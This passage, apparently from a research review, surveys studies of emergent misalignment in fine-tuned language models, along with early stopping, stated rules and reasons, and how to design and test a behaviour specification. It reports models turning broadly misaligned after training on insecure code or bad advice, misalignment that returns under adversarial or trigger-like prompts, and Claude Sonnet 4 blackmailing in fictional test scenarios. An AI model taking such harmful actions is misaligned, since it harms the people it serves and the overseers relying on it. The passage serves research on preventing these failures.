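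Studies of emergent misalignment come closer to measuring that, and variety matters more in them. Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when they trained models on fewer unique pieces of insecure code for more passes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned.

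A single pass over a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full dataset. A single pass over 1% did not, but 59 examples in batches of 16 give the model only four updates. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the small sets until the number of updates matched the full run. The most influential 1% then produced most of the full run's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

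One study estimated each example's influence by comparing the direction in which it moves the weights with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. Training on one selected 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% gave only 20%. Removing the least influential fifth of the data raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%, so some of those examples may have been reducing misalignment.

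A designer would struggle to pick the influential examples by reading them. These examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting for those qualities worked less well than selecting by estimated influence. The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Computing the scores also requires a model that has already become misaligned on the full dataset, so the method is more useful for explaining a result than for someone who has only a few examples.

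Extra passes over a large, varied dataset change little. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the average rate of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B was 31.9% after one pass, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Repeating the data can make up for too few updates, but it doesn't add missing cases.

### Stopping early

If a model learns the task first and overgeneralises later, a developer could stop training after the first stage and before the second. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, tested this by saving versions of each model during a 40-step training run on insecure code. It looked for the latest version that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code.

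In the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the last version saved before misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the coding task on average (range 75% to 100%). In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, and its alignment declined sharply after that. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such saved versions, so the alternative tested on GPT-4o was a learning rate of 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

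Early stopping did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. The test questions were about harm and safety, which overlap with medical advice much more than with code, so some of the measured misalignment may have been the trained behaviour itself rather than an overgeneralization. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues report a similar result. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and runs that had learned the data equally well were about equally misaligned. None of the schedules led to a narrower solution, which fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is more stable and efficient.

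A version that seems safe may also misbehave on questions the developer didn't ask. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B became about as misaligned as the fully trained one, although the early-stopped DeepSeek model was no more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. More training can also undo other safeguards. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented emergent misalignment during one pass over the training data by constraining a model's internal features, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several passes.

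It is unknown whether any of this applies to a single repeated example. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn the task before the broader tendency. But if it trains on only one, it may memorise the text and learn the task at the same time, and a developer would need to test it on other inputs to see whether it had learned the task or only memorised the text.

### Rules and reasons in place of examples

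A written rule can cover cases that no example shows. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) measured how many fine-tuning examples one rule could replace. Each rule was a short Python program that turned one whole number into another through random arithmetic. Each example was a word problem with one input and the program's output, sometimes with the steps written out.

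Training had two stages:

1. Qwen3-14B learned 100 programs from both their code and worked examples, which taught it how code relates to behaviour.
2. It then learned 100 new programs from their code alone, without seeing any of them run.

Afterwards, the model had to run the new programs without the code in its prompt, and got 37% of the answers right. Either stage alone gave little or no success. Cook and colleagues also gave other copies of the model worked examples of a new program instead of its code. It took up to 100 examples to match the result from a single piece of code.

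The claim in the paper's subtitle, that an instruction is worth 100 examples, therefore holds only after the first stage of training, which used 3,000 worked examples of other programs. Every copy of the model in the comparison had received that training. The model also saw each new program five times, and varying the wording of the request around the code was essential. Putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

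A second experiment is closer to the problem of accidental features. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o some invented ciphers, which shift letters along the alphabet by a chosen number of places. Most of the demonstrations used the same few shifts, so a model trained only on demonstrations did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts, and training on both worked best. The code corrected the bias in the demonstrations, and the demonstrations probably helped the model carry out the code.

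de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a much simpler rule, putting every final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as gifts. The target behaviour was to use the box everywhere, but every example was about maths.

| Training data | Boxed answers outside maths |
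|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples, each with an unrelated neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples, each with a sentence that states the rule | 94.5% |
| Same as above, without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The training answers included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer. A model that writes this sentence tends to box its answer, and adding the sentence to the start of an untrained answer also made boxing more likely. But the rule still generalised when the sentence appeared at different points in the training answers.

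De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect of the neutral sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Perhaps the model learned to write the sentence in reply to any question, and writing it then led the model to box its answer. If so, boxed answers outside maths should usually contain the sentence, which would be easy to check. Until someone checks, part of the gain from stating a rule may come from adding a fixed sentence, whatever it says.

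Including reasons in the training answers also helped with a more complex behaviour, giving weight to animal suffering. Qwen3.5-4B learned this from advice questions about food, pets and pests. It showed more concern for animals when the training answers explained why the animals' welfare mattered than when they gave the same recommendation for ordinary practical reasons. It still answered questions about coding and scientific facts normally. This limit presumably came from the model's prior, since animal welfare, unlike boxing, has an obvious range of relevance.

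The largest test comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional scenarios that gave it a motive. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%.

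Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its written principles, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate why it helped, but it does show that thousands of correct demonstrations can leave most of a problem in place.

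Words can also become spurious features. Describing insecure code in the training data as educational had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such data and found that misaligned answers returned when a test question mentioned an educational purpose. They found a similar problem with *inoculation prompts*, which are training prompts that describe the bad behaviour as wanted. System prompts of a similar form could later trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning.

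### What a specification should contain

Based on the count, a starting set for a behaviour the model already has would be ten to twenty varied requests where it should appear, each paired with a near miss. This number is an inference, because none of these studies planted a known set of irrelevant features and measured how many examples it took to remove them. The table shows what each part of a specification could look like for the three interventions.

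| Part | Steering vector | Fine-tuning | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied positives | Contrast pairs on different subjects and in different formats | Examples that differ in subject, language, length and wording | A few examples that differ as much as possible |
| Near-miss negatives | The other text in each pair, and ordinary questions when optimising a vector | Near copies with normal answers, mixed in from the start | At least one near copy with a normal answer |
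| Stated scope | A condition in the software that adds the vector | A rule or reason in the training answers | A written instruction |
| Held-back tests | Repeated at each steering strength | Repeated on saved versions of the model | Repeated over several attempts |

The evidence for using varied positive examples is strongest for steering, where Xenos and colleagues deliberately added a spurious topic to the examples and measured how much it harmed steering. The evidence for fine-tuning is less direct, because the advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* differed from the test scenarios in many ways besides their variety.

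Kaczér and colleagues found evidence that near misses help, but in training sets with thousands of examples. We are inferring that a handful would work, although changing one of eight identical labels in a prompt did recover much of a model's accuracy. In fine-tuning, it probably helps if the model writes the ordinary answers itself. De la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing in a model's own answers from the start preserved both its general ability and the new behaviour. Adding them only afterwards restored the ability but weakened the behaviour.

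Good evidence supports stating the scope in a prompt, since one instruction was enough to switch GPT-3 from sentiment to topic. In fine-tuning, the boxing experiment shows that a stated rule can widen a behaviour, but it didn't test whether a sentence such as "I do this only in maths" can narrow one. A steering vector can't contain a written rule, so the limit has to come from the software or from training the vector with a penalty. A condition in the software would work only as well as it could recognise the right questions.

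The held-back tests need to include questions that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment on such questions that the standard questions had missed. For the lock example, one test could ask in French how detectives lift fingerprints, which the model should answer. Another could ask in Spanish how to disable a shop's alarm before a burglary, which it should refuse. If the model fails these tests, the designer shouldn't move them into the training set without replacing them, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their test improved results on that test but not on the broader audit.

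A small set of tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each test, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 1.4% rate from the seafood question, 100 answers would include no misaligned ones about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean answers, so a designer may need far more examples to check a behaviour than to teach it.
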